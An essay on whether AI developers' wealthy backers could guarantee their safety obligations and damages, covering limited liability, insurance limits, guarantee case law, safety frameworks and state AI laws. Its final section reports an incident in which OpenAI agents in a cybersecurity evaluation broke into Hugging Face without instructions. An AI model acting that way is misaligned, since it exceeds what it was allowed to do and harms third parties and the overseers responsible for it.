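# Parent and investor guarantees for AI developers' safety obligations

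## Developers, their backers, and the limit on what a developer can pay

A guarantee is a promise to a third party to answer for someone else's obligation if they fail to meet it. A relative may guarantee a student's rent, and a holding company may guarantee a subsidiary's bank loan. Under a parent or investor guarantee for AI safety, a wealthy company that owns or funds an AI developer would promise to meet the developer's safety obligations if the developer did not. AI developers here are companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, that train the most capable ("frontier") AI models. A safety obligation is any enforceable commitment or duty about safety, including the debt a developer would owe to people its systems had harmed.

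A parent company owns enough of a developer to control it, as Alphabet does with Google DeepMind. A strategic investor holds only a minority stake and also does business with the developer, usually by selling it computing power, as Amazon does with Anthropic. The word "backer" covers both. Oil groups already guarantee the cost of removing their subsidiaries' offshore platforms, and technology companies guarantee some data-centre leases. The case for asking AI backers for similar guarantees rests on two claims, that a developer could owe more than it can pay and that the law would not make its shareholders pay the rest. The first claim depends on the developer and the size of the damage, while company law supports the second in most cases.

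### Limited liability and the judgment-proof problem

Under limited liability, shareholders lose at most what they invested when their company cannot pay. Suppose a shipping group worth $5 billion puts $10 million into a new company that stores solvents. A tank leaks, and a court orders the storage company to pay its neighbours $50 million. The company sells everything it has and pays them the $12 million it raises, which leaves them $38 million short. The shipping group loses its $10 million and owes nothing more, although the whole award equals one per cent of its wealth.

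Lawyers call the storage company judgment-proof, meaning that it cannot pay in full the damages a court may award against it. Whether a company is judgment-proof depends on the size of the claim, and this one could have paid $5 million. Once damages pass $12 million, its owners lose the same amount whether the leak does $50 million of harm or $500 million, which weakens their financial motive to guard against the worse leak.

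Courts set limited liability aside only in unusual circumstances, but a parent or investor can agree to be liable for a company's debts by signing a guarantee. If the shipping group had guaranteed the storage company's debts to its neighbours, the neighbours could have collected the missing $38 million from the group.

### Who owns the developers

Some developers are part of a wealthy company. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, Meta runs its own laboratory, and Elon Musk merged his developer xAI into his rocket company SpaceX, which went public in June 2026 at a value of about $1.77 trillion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Anyone harmed by these developers' models may not be able to collect from the whole group, because a corporate group consists of separate companies, and limited liability protects a company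 that holds shares just as it protects a human shareholder.

Alphabet is a holding company, and Google is its subsidiary. If Google owed damages for a model it had trained and sold, the victims would have a claim on the company that earns nearly all of the group's revenue, and a guarantee from Alphabet would add little. If the only company at fault were a small research subsidiary with few assets, the victims would be in the same position as the storage company's neighbours, because limited liability would protect the rest of the group, one of the richest in the world, from their claims. When a developer belongs to a group, the victims' chances of being paid therefore depend on which legal entity owes the debt. The group has considerable influence over this because it decides which of its companies trains a model, which releases it and which signs the contracts.

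OpenAI is a separate company, but Microsoft is a very large minority shareholder. Microsoft held about 27 per cent after OpenAI restructured in October 2025; its stake fell to 25 per cent in June 2026 and to 24 per cent in September, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). By contract, Microsoft also keeps commercial rights to OpenAI's products through 2032, as Associated Press' *Microsoft beats Wall Street expectations with $81.3B revenue* (2026) reported, though the licence is no longer exclusive. MarketBeat's *Why OpenAI’s IPO Plans Could Be a Massive Win for Microsoft* (2026) reports that OpenAI has committed to buy $250 billion of computing from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, and that it will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap. Business with OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter to the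 end of September 2026, nearly 11 per cent of its sales.

None of this makes Microsoft liable for OpenAI's debts. As a shareholder, it can lose at most the roughly $13 billion it invested between 2019 and 2023 and its much larger paper gain on that investment.

At Anthropic the separation goes further, because its strategic investors have no vote. After Anthropic's stock-market listing on 19 November 2026, Amazon holds 14.7 per cent of its capital stock and Google 13.7 per cent, according to the amended filing reported in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Both hold Class N shares, which carry the same economic rights as the ordinary Class A shares but no votes. A Class N share becomes a voting share only when its holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer, according to Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del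 capital de Anthropic* (2026). Amazon also holds notes that it could convert into enough shares to raise its stake to 23.8 per cent, but it has chosen not to waive a contractual cap on its ownership. Infobae gives that cap as 12 per cent, presumably of a wider count of shares, since Amazon's reported stake already exceeds it. Google's cap is 14.99 per cent.

The holders of two special shares control Anthropic. The seven co-founders jointly hold a Class F share with 50.1 per cent of the vote, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a Class T share that elects four of the seven directors. Neither share carries any claim on the profits. If Amazon or Google gave a guarantee, they would therefore risk their money on decisions they have no vote on.

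For OpenAI and Anthropic, an outsider would have to take on a debt that the law does not assign to it. There are also fewer outsiders than the list of deals suggests, because some back both developers. Amazon agreed in February 2026 to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, $35 billion of it subject to conditions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's up to $110 billion raise lines up almost exactly* (2026). Microsoft bought $1 billion of Anthropic's Class N stock alongside the listing. Nvidia has invested in both companies. If each developer obtained guarantees from its own backers, some companies would be guarantors for more than one developer, and an accident that struck several developers at once would test whether those companies could pay on all their guarantees together.

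Some backers have also promised to supply more capital. According to Infobae, Amazon committed up to $20 billion beyond what it has already invested in Anthropic, and Google up to $30 billion, including its $10 billion purchase at the listing. These promises differ from guarantees because they are made to Anthropic, in exchange for shares, and an injured third party could not ordinarily enforce them.

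### What a developer could pay

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) contains the most careful attempt to work out which developers are judgment-proof. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, asked whether each developer could survive an unexpected liability of $20 billion. He based that figure on the insurance market, not on a prediction of what an AI disaster would cost. The largest property and casualty policies run to a few billion dollars each, and he judged that a company holding several of them could get at most $20 billion of cover.

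Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon passed easily. Each had net assets and yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions and a market value in the trillions. Start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere looked likely to fail. Their assets are mostly software, reputation and know-how, which fetch little in a forced sale, and their staff can leave for a competitor because California law voids non-compete clauses. Trout thought Anthropic might be an exception because it might persuade investors to put in more money. He was unsure about OpenAI because investors might either rescue it or rush to sell.

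Trout's assessment of xAI, which had not yet joined SpaceX, shows how easy it is to overlook limited liability. Trout judged xAI "considerably less judgment-proof" than its low revenue implied, partly because of its supercomputer and partly because its backer, Elon Musk, was the richest man in the world, with a fortune of about $374 billion. xAI's creditors could reach the supercomputer, at least if xAI owned the chips in it, but they could not reach Musk's fortune unless he had guaranteed the debt. Similarly, the wealth of the four large companies is available to pay a claim only if the claim is against a company in the group that holds that wealth.

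Trout's mid-2025 figures for Anthropic, a valuation of about $60 billion and annualised revenue of about $2 billion, are now too low. When Anthropic filed for its listing in October 2026, it disclosed $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June, according to the newsletter thezvi, which drew the figures from the prospectus. At the end of September the total was $131.8 billion. The listing and a simultaneous private sale of Class N stock then raised about $104.8 billion after fees, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026). That brings the total to roughly $237 billion, before subtracting anything Anthropic has spent since September. A $20 billion judgment would take about a twelfth of it.

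OpenAI's position is less clear, because it is still private and the figures come from leaks. It lost $13.5 billion from operations in the third quarter of 2026, against Anthropic's $567 million, according to Financial Times figures cited in Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026). Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн* reports revenue of about $10 billion for the same quarter. Reuters' *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), relaying a report in The Information, gives a projected cash burn of $45 billion for 2026 and another $40 billion for 2027.

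OpenAI has so far covered such losses by raising money, including $122 billion in March 2026 (counting Amazon's conditional $35 billion). A $20 billion judgment would equal a little over five months of its current cash burn. OpenAI could probably raise that much in ordinary times, but it might not be able to after a disaster. In November, when it faced no such judgment, it sought up to $30 billion and raised $15 billion, at a lower valuation than it had proposed, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*.

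Even Anthropic has less cash available than its total suggests. It has committed about $900.9 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $70.7 billion due within twelve months of the end of September, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*. Anthropic owes much of this money whether or not it uses the capacity. If nothing went wrong, revenue of about $17 billion a quarter would roughly cover the first year's bill, before any other costs. But an accident that led to a huge damages claim might also drive away customers or lead a regulator to halt the model concerned, so revenue would fall just as the claim arrived. Lenders already see some risk in Anthropic, whose bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade.

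The commitments would matter again in a bankruptcy. Shareholders are paid last, after everyone to whom the company owes money. Suppliers with broken contracts normally rank equally with accident victims, and creditors of the same rank share what is left in proportion to their claims. Anthropic's largest suppliers include its own investors. It has agreed to spend $111 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $31 billion with Microsoft. Suppose that Anthropic had $237 billion left, that victims held claims of $125 billion, and that suppliers still claimed $300 billion after renting their machines to other customers. Each creditor would get about 56 cents on the dollar, and the victims would receive some $70 billion, although the company had begun with enough to pay them in full. Without a guarantee, a backer that sells computing power could therefore compete with the victims for the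 developer's money. OpenAI already owed Microsoft $7.2 billion for past business at the end of September.

### The insurance gap

A company that promises to pay more than it owns usually relies on insurance. Trout lists policies that developers hold for professional errors, bodily injury and property damage, and cyber incidents, and reports that insurance brokers expect these to cover most of the harms seen so far, such as false information from a chatbot. Coverage for large disasters is more limited, because the policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. They also limit what the insurer pays for any single underlying error, however many people sue over it, and insurers have begun to write exclusions for AI itself.

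The only public figure for a developer's cover is OpenAI's. It had obtained about $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks, according to an October 2025 Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. That is 1.5 per cent of the sum in Trout's test. Anthropic was then using its own money to help pay a single settlement of $1.5 billion, five times OpenAI's reported cover. OpenAI was considering self-insurance, which would mean setting aside part of the roughly $60 billion it held from investors. Such a reserve may speed up payment and keep the money from being spent on chips, but it adds nothing to what the developer is worth, so victims would be drawing on the same funds as before.

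Anthropic told prospective investors in its IPO filing that a catastrophic incident could exceed the capacity of any one insurer and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", as quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. A company has reason to overstate such dangers in a prospectus, because a disclosed risk is harder to sue over later. Long lists of risks are common in these documents, as CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* notes. But the warning is consistent with Trout's separate estimate of the market. All American property and casualty insurers together hold a surplus of around $1.1 trillion, which also has to support every other risk they cover.

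### Losses larger than a developer

Trout chose $20 billion because insurers could conceivably pay it, so a developer that passes his test may still be judgment-proof against a real catastrophe. Hurricane Katrina, for example, caused $125 billion in damage in 2005 prices, according to the US National Hurricane Center. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that the coronavirus pandemic would cost the United States about $16 trillion. A court would not necessarily charge all of a comparable loss to one developer, but these totals can be compared with the money that might be available.

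| Sum | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's reported cover for AI risks, October 2025 (The Decoder) | 0.3 |
| Liability in Trout's test | 20 |
| Microsoft's net profit, July to September 2026 (Infobae) | 36.6 |
| Hurricane Katrina | 125 |
| Anthropic's cash and investments in September, plus the listing's proceeds | about 237 |
| Surplus of all US property and casualty insurers (Trout) | about 1,100 |
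| Amazon's market value, 16 November 2026 (Asianet Newsable) | 2,790 |
| Alphabet's market value, 16 November 2026 (Asianet Newsable) | 3,490 |
| The pandemic in the United States | about 16,000 |

A large backer could pay for damage on the scale of Hurricane Katrina. The sum equals about ten months of Microsoft's profit at its latest rate, and Alphabet and Amazon are of similar size. The loss would be painful, and shareholders would certainly question why their company had volunteered to cover it, but none of the three would fail. On paper, Anthropic could now pay it too. But after also paying the computing bills due within the year, it would have about $41 billion left, before counting new revenue, and some $830 billion of commitments still to come. OpenAI would need its investors to supply most of the money, and a smaller developer would fail long before the damages reached that level.

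This is the range in which a guarantee would bring victims money they could not otherwise get. It begins where the developer's own resources run out, which may be at a few hundred million dollars for a start-up and a couple of hundred billion for Anthropic. It ends somewhere in the hundreds of billions, where even Alphabet or Microsoft would struggle to pay. Anthropic's new wealth has narrowed the range in its own case, but has not helped anyone harmed by a developer that has not raised such sums.

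No backer could cover the cost of a pandemic. Alphabet and Amazon together had a market value of about $6.3 trillion in mid-November, well under half the estimated cost. Market value is also a poor guide to what a company could pay after such an event, because its shares would fall with everyone else's. For disasters that commercial insurance can't cover, Trout has proposed that the government act openly as insurer of last resort and charge developers premiums that reflect the risk.

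## What a guarantee is, and which safety commitments one could cover

If a loss is too large for a developer to pay but not for its backer, the amount victims could collect under a guarantee depends on the guarantee's wording and on the debt it covers. A guarantee has three parties: the developer, the beneficiary to whom the developer owes something, and the guarantor. Suppose a court orders a developer to pay a hospital chain $400 million, the developer can pay only $100 million, and Microsoft, as guarantor, pays the rest. Microsoft could then claim its $300 million back from the developer, although a claim on an insolvent company may be worth little.

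The developer's debt to the hospitals is the underlying obligation, and it limits what Microsoft owes under the guarantee. If an appeal court cut the award to $250 million, Microsoft would owe $150 million, and if the court overturned the award, Microsoft would owe nothing. A guarantee therefore gives victims a second company to collect from, but only for what the developer already owes them.

### Money, acts and demands

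A payment guarantee covers money that the developer owes, while a performance guarantee covers an act, such as running a safety test. In a performance guarantee, the guarantor promises that the developer will perform the act and, in some contracts, promises to perform it itself if the developer does not. The two kinds of guarantee differ less in court, because the usual remedy for a broken promise is money.

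The leading English case is the House of Lords' *Moschi v Lep Services Ltd* (1972), usually cited as *Moschi v Lep Air Services* (1973). Gabriel Moschi controlled a company called Rolloswin, which owed money to the freight agents who handled its imports. The agents held its goods as security and released them in return for weekly instalments of £6,000. Moschi "personally guaranteed the performance" of this schedule, up to a total of £40,000. By 22 December 1967 the company had paid only £10,060 of the £24,000 then due, and the agents ended the contract. Moschi argued that the later instalments had never fallen due, so the company had not failed to pay them and he was not liable.

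Lord Reid agreed that this would be a good defence for a guarantor who had promised only to pay any instalment the debtor missed, since he would owe nothing for an instalment that never fell due. But Moschi had promised that the company would carry out its contract. When the company broke the contract, he broke his promise too and owed the agents the loss that followed. The court held him liable for £29,930, roughly the £40,000 limit less what the company had paid. Lord Diplock described a guarantor's duty as one "to see to it" that the debtor performs (case summary, *Lep Air Services v Rolloswin Investments Ltd; Moschi v LEP Air Services*). If the debtor does not, the guarantor owes the creditor whatever the debtor would have owed.

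This way of measuring the debt creates a problem for guarantees of safety work. Suppose a developer contracts with California to have outside experts test each of its models before release, and Amazon guarantees that promise. The developer then releases an untested model and nothing goes wrong. Both companies have broken their promises, but the state has lost nothing, so ordinary damages would be close to zero. The contract would need to fix the damages in advance, say at $500 million for each untested release. Courts enforce such clauses unless the sum is out of all proportion to the interest it protects.

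Moschi's guarantee was capped at £40,000, so £8,000 of the £48,000 his company owed the agents had no guarantor. An uncapped guarantee covers the whole debt, however large it grows. With a $20 billion cap, a backer would know the most it could owe, but the victims of a $125 billion disaster would have to seek most of their compensation elsewhere. The contract also has to state whether the cap applies to each accident or to all accidents combined. If it applies to all of them combined, the first victims' claims could use it up.

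Guarantees also differ in what the beneficiary must show before the guarantor pays. Under an ordinary guarantee, the beneficiary must prove that the debtor defaulted, and a dispute over whether an AI model caused an accident could take years. Under a demand guarantee, the guarantor pays on receiving a written demand in the agreed form, and any argument comes afterwards. The Court of Appeal's decision in *Edward Owen Engineering Ltd v Barclays Bank International Ltd* (1978) shows how harsh this can be. An English company agreed to put up greenhouses in Libya and arranged a performance guarantee for ten per cent of the price through its bank. The company withdrew because the Libyan customers did not open a satisfactory letter of credit, but the customers still claimed on the guarantee. The court held that the bank had to honour it because only clear fraud would have excused the bank from paying.

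A demand guarantee could pay accident victims within weeks, but the backer could also have to pay for accidents that the developer did not cause. One compromise is to require a certificate from a regulator or an independent expert before payment. A certificate is quicker to obtain than a court judgment and harder to abuse than a bare demand.

### Promises that resemble guarantees

An indemnity is a promise to compensate someone for a loss, whether or not anybody else is liable for it. If Google indemnified a hospital against losses from a developer's model, Google would have to pay even if a court found the developer not liable. Courts decide whether a promise is a guarantee or an indemnity from its wording, not from the document's title.

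A comfort letter is a parent's written reassurance about its subsidiary's debts, and a parent often offers one after refusing a guarantee. In *Kleinwort Benson Ltd v Malaysia Mining Corporation* (1989), the mining group refused to guarantee a bank's loan to its metals-trading subsidiary. It wrote instead that its policy was to ensure that the subsidiary could always meet its liabilities to the bank. The subsidiary did not repay, and the bank sued the group. The first judge found for the bank, but the Court of Appeal reversed the decision. It held that the letter stated the group's policy at the time without promising to keep it, so the group had accepted "a moral responsibility only".

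Four other instruments do some of the work of a guarantee.

| Instrument | Who promises what | Position of an injured third party |
|---|---|---|
| Keepwell agreement | A parent promises its subsidiary, and sometimes the subsidiary's lenders, to keep it solvent | Usually cannot sue the parent, which promised the victim nothing, but may find more money in the subsidiary |
| Surety bond | A specialist company, often an insurer, answers for the developer's obligation in return for a fee | Can claim up to a fixed sum if the bond names the victim or a public body acting for victims |
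| Letter of credit | A bank pays a named beneficiary who presents the agreed documents | Gets quick payment up to a fixed sum, but only if named or represented |
| Insurance | An insurer covers the developer's own losses in return for a premium | Depends on the policy's limits and exclusions |

An insurer expects to bear the losses it covers, but a surety or a bank expects the developer to repay it and often asks for collateral first. The start-ups most likely to be judgment-proof therefore have the most trouble obtaining these instruments. A backer may give a guarantee without collateral because it already has a financial interest in the developer.

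### The copyright indemnities

Backers already make one kind of promise about the behaviour of AI models. Some business customers of Microsoft, Google and Amazon feared that copyright owners would sue them over text or images that the companies' AI tools produced, so the three companies offered indemnities. If a copyright owner sues a customer over covered output, the company that sold the tool bears the cost.

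The cover was narrow when the Financial Times described it in an article carried by the NZ Herald, though the terms may have changed since. Amazon covered its own models, such as Titan, and some of its applications. Google excluded models that customers had adapted with their own data, while Microsoft included them. Amazon's protection lapsed if the customer's adaptation had caused the infringement. None of the three covered other companies' models on its cloud platform, except that Microsoft covered tools running on OpenAI's models. Amazon and Google did not cover Anthropic's models, even though both had already invested in the company.

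Microsoft's promise is the closest of these to a backer's guarantee, because it puts Microsoft's money behind the output of a developer in which it holds a minority stake. But Microsoft makes the promise to its own customer and must keep it whether or not OpenAI has done anything wrong, so it is not a guarantee of OpenAI's debts. Neither an author who sued OpenAI for copying her books nor someone injured by an OpenAI model could call on it. The indemnities show that a backer will take on a legal risk created by a developer's model when this helps it sell a product. One lawyer told the Financial Times that customers needed the assurance before they would buy. By then the companies had added filters to catch infringing output and had become more confident that claims would be rare, but they still did not want to give "unbounded" protection.

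### Why a guarantee needs something owed

Developers make most of their safety promises in documents they write themselves. A safety framework, for example, sets out the tests a developer will run and the safeguards it will apply as its models become more capable. A backer's guarantee of the framework would arguably cover nothing until somebody made the framework binding. The argument is that a guarantee is a promise to answer for something another person owes, and a developer that may rewrite its framework whenever it likes owes nobody compliance with it.

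Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped the pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Suppose Amazon had guaranteed the framework in 2025. If "the framework" meant whatever version was in force, the guarantee would have stopped covering the pledge in February without anyone breaking a promise. Even before February, it is unclear who could have collected. Anthropic had made the pledge to the public, and no particular person had a right to the pause or a claim for money if it did not happen. Legally, the pledge was much like the mining group's comfort letter, in that each accurately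 described a policy its author remained free to change.

The first premise holds for guarantees in the strict sense, but a backer could avoid it by making a different kind of promise. Amazon could agree to pay a public fund $5 billion if Anthropic trained a model above a stated level of capability without a stated safeguard. This would be Amazon's own promise, so Anthropic would not have to owe anyone anything. The parties would still have to make the commitment binding, though on Amazon instead of Anthropic, by fixing the wording of the safeguard, choosing someone to judge whether Anthropic had met it, and naming a person entitled to the money.

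The second premise was true of most frameworks until recently but now needs qualifying. California's SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a developer whose group takes in more than $500 million a year to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and comply with it. A developer that breaks its own framework owes the state a civil penalty. Developers therefore owe compliance with the current text of their frameworks, but they may change that text as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. If Anthropic's pause pledge had been in a framework published under the statute, breaking the pledge would have been a violation, but Anthropic could have removed it without violating the statute by publishing the revised framework and its reasons in time.

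Laws against misleading the public qualify the premise further. SB 53 forbids a large developer from making materially false statements about its compliance with its framework, and a listed company that misleads investors may owe them damages. These laws punish a developer for claiming to follow a policy that it ignores, but they do not stop it from announcing a weaker one. A guarantee of a framework is therefore worth only as much as the part that the developer cannot withdraw on its own.

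### Obligations a backer could guarantee

Damages for harm are the best candidate for a guarantee, because a backer can pay them as well as the developer can and they may exceed what the developer has. But victims would first have to win in court. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*) that American courts are unlikely under current law to hold AI makers strictly liable, meaning liable without fault. Victims would have to show that the developer had been negligent in testing, releasing or monitoring its model, and if they failed, neither the developer nor the guarantor would owe them damages. A court may also divide responsibility among the developer, the cloud provider, the business that built a product on the model and the user. If it assigned the developer 30 per cent of a $10 billion loss, a guarantee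 of the developer's debts would normally cover $3 billion.

Nobody knows in advance who the victims of an accident will be, so the guarantee can't list them by name. It could cover anyone who holds a final judgment against the developer for harm done by its models, or it could name a public body to collect and distribute the money. A guarantee made only to a regulator that has no duty to pass the money on might leave the victims with nothing.

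Fines are also debts, and a backer could easily guarantee them, but most are too small for a guarantee to matter. The largest are in the EU's AI Act, where Article 101 lets the European Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's latest revenue of about $17 billion a quarter, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion, which the company could pay from cash. A guarantee would help mainly with a small developer, or with one that kept its assets out of the regulator's reach.

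The American state laws impose much smaller penalties. In California the maximum is $1 million per violation. Illinois' governor signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's enrolled text sets a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The act's framework duty and yearly independent audit begin in 2028. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as substantially harmonised. In California and Illinois only the attorney general can sue for the penalties, and the Illinois act rules out private suits for violations. Both laws leave other remedies in place, so an accident victim could still bring an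 ordinary negligence claim.

Under these two statutes, a developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together pass the revenue threshold, but only the developer owes any penalty. An affiliate is any company that controls the developer, is controlled by it or shares its controller. Alphabet's revenue would therefore count towards the size of a small Alphabet subsidiary that trained a frontier model, but Alphabet would not owe the subsidiary's penalty. Amazon's revenue would not count towards Anthropic's, because Amazon does not control Anthropic. Illinois will also require large developers to disclose their owners. A private company must name everyone who holds five per cent or more, while a publicly traded company need name only holders of at least half. OpenAI would have to name Microsoft, but Anthropic, now that its shares trade publicly, would not have to name Amazon or Google.

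Contracts give more scope for guarantees, because the parties can write the obligation to suit one. A government agency that buys a developer's models, a large customer or an insurer could require named safeguards, a fixed payment for each breach and a guarantee from a backer. Neither side can ordinarily change a contract without the other's agreement, whereas a developer can change a framework on its website by itself. A contract is therefore the most direct way to turn a voluntary commitment into one a backer can guarantee.

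The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is at the opposite extreme because it is voluntary and legally unenforceable. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), Trump called it "morally binding", which is almost exactly how the English court described the mining group's comfort letter. A company that ignored the Accord would owe nobody anything, so a guarantee would have nothing to cover. The government could change this by putting the same terms into a contract with each company.

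Duties to act are harder to guarantee even when they bind the developer. If an oil company fails to remove a platform, its parent can hire a contractor to do the work, but only the company training a model can pause the training. Amazon and Google have no votes at Anthropic and could not order a pause. They supply much of its computing power and might be able to withhold it, but their contracts may forbid this. Anthropic also buys computing power from Microsoft, so losing one supplier would slow a training run without necessarily ending it.

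A guarantor with good security staff could help protect a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, but it could not make them secret again once a thief had copied them. In both cases, a performance guarantee would become a promise to pay money after the failure. The contract would have to specify the sum, for the same reason as with the untested model.

### How a liability shield would remove the debt

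Since a guarantor owes only what the developer owes, a law that cancels the developer's debt also cancels the guarantor's. The Illinois General Assembly considered such a law in 2026, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444). The bill would shield a developer from liability for "critical harms" it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had followed the protocol before releasing the model. Critical harms are the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage, caused either by weapons of mass destruction or by the criminal conduct of a model acting without meaningful human intervention.

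The shield would apply in the cases where guarantees are most useful. If a developer's negligence led a model to injure 99 people in an attack of this kind, the victims could sue the developer and collect from its guarantor, but if it injured 100, they could collect from neither. A guarantee would remain useful for reckless conduct, though recklessness is harder to prove than negligence. An indemnity from the backer might still apply if it covered the victims' losses directly, because it would not depend on the developer's liability.

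*Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reported that OpenAI backed the bill and Anthropic opposed it. OpenAI argued that the approach reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic's head of state government relations called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that intent and recklessness are not the usual standard for companies engaged in highly dangerous activities. Experts thought the bill was unlikely to pass. The Senate sent it back to its Assignments committee on 22 May 2026 after it missed its deadlines (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026), and the bill tracker BillTrack50 still showed that as the last action in July. The state instead enacted SB 315, which contains no such shield.

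### When a change releases the guarantor

A guarantor can also be released if the beneficiary and the debtor change their agreement without its consent. The rule comes from the English case *Holme v Brunskill* (1878). A farmer rented 234 acres in Cumberland with a flock of 700 sheep, and a guarantor promised that the farmer would return the flock in good condition. During the tenancy, the farmer gave back a field of about seven acres and the landlord reduced his rent by £10 a year, but nobody told the guarantor. At the end of the lease the flock was smaller and in poor condition, and the landlord claimed on the guarantee. The Court of Appeal released the guarantor, even though a jury had found that the loss of the field made no material difference to the farmer's obligations.

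Lord Justice Cotton said that a guarantor remains bound only if the change is obviously insubstantial or obviously cannot harm him. If there is doubt, the court will not investigate the effect, because the guarantor is entitled to decide for himself whether to accept the new terms. Even careful businesses still lose guarantees under this rule. In a case described by the law firm Pinsent Masons, a landlord held a guarantee of the lease of Payless DIY, then a subsidiary of the retailer WH Smith. In 1987 an earlier landlord had allowed Payless to build a garden centre on the site. Payless collapsed in 2011, and the courts held that the garden centre had released the guarantor 24 years earlier. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, has a similar rule in section 2819 of its Civil Code, although a guarantor there can waive it in advance.

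Suppose Anthropic had promised California by contract to follow its own 2025 framework, including the pause pledge, and Amazon had guaranteed both this promise and any damages for harm. If Anthropic then weakened the framework, the effect would depend on how the contract referred to the framework.

If Anthropic had promised to follow the framework "as amended from time to time", it could remove the pledge without changing the contract. Amazon would probably remain bound, but only to guarantee compliance with the weaker text. If the contract had instead held Anthropic to the 2025 text, announcing a new policy would not change what Anthropic owed the state. Continuing to train without adequate safeguards would be a breach, and Amazon would be liable for it under the guarantee. The rule in *Holme v Brunskill* would not release Amazon, because it applies to changes the beneficiary has agreed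 to.

The state could lose Amazon's guarantee if it agreed to the new policy without Amazon's consent. Dropping the pledge would help Amazon by leaving Anthropic with one fewer promise to break, but it might also make an accident more likely, and Amazon had guaranteed the damages. Since the change would not be obviously harmless to Amazon, Amazon could claim release from the whole guarantee. The same could happen if the state negotiated stricter safeguards without Amazon's consent, because these would give Anthropic more duties that it might fail to meet.

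Commercial guarantees usually deal with this through a clause in which the guarantor agrees in advance to later amendments. But in *Triodos Bank v Dobbs*, the Court of Appeal held that such a clause did not cover a new agreement presented as an amendment of the old one, according to Mondaq's *Does a variation to an obligation arising under a facility agreement discharge a guarantee*. Courtney, in *Rethinking the Variation Rule for Guarantees*, examines how courts restrict these clauses using the "purview" of a guarantee, roughly the range of dealings it was meant to cover. A thoroughly rewritten framework might fall outside that range. A demand guarantee avoids the problem because a change to the underlying contract does not discharge it, according to *Material variation of the underlying contract*, a chapter of a book on refund guarantees.

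A clause freezing the original text would stop a developer from shrinking its obligation by editing a web page, but it would also preserve the text's mistakes. A test designed for the models of 2025 may reveal little about those of 2027, and SB 53 requires developers to review their frameworks every year. A better clause would treat the original safeguards as a minimum. The developer could replace one only if an independent auditor certified that the substitute protected the public at least as well. The backer would consent in advance to any change certified this way. It would have to trust the auditor, and might ask for a higher fee or a lower cap.

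### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. About 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had no public guarantee from a backer. Suppose Microsoft had guaranteed OpenAI's debts for harm caused by its models, up to $20 billion.

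Hugging Face would be the obvious beneficiary if the guarantee covered anyone to whom OpenAI owed damages. If it named only the state of California, Hugging Face would have to rely on the state to claim on its behalf. Hugging Face's customers could also be beneficiaries if the intrusion had harmed them, but each would have to show its own loss.

OpenAI's liability is less clear. Hugging Face could claim for lost business and the cost of investigating the intrusion and repairing its systems, but it would probably have to prove that OpenAI had been negligent in containing its agents. Laws against computer intrusion often require intent, and courts have yet to settle whose intent counts when an AI agent acts without instructions. Axios reported that more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the incident. Those requests may lead to claims under consumer-protection,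 privacy or computer-crime laws.

SB 53 would add little. An autonomous cyberattack falls within its definition of catastrophic risk only if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. OpenAI could owe a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it had broken its own framework. If Hugging Face's losses were $200 million, OpenAI could pay them itself, and Microsoft would pay nothing unless OpenAI refused.

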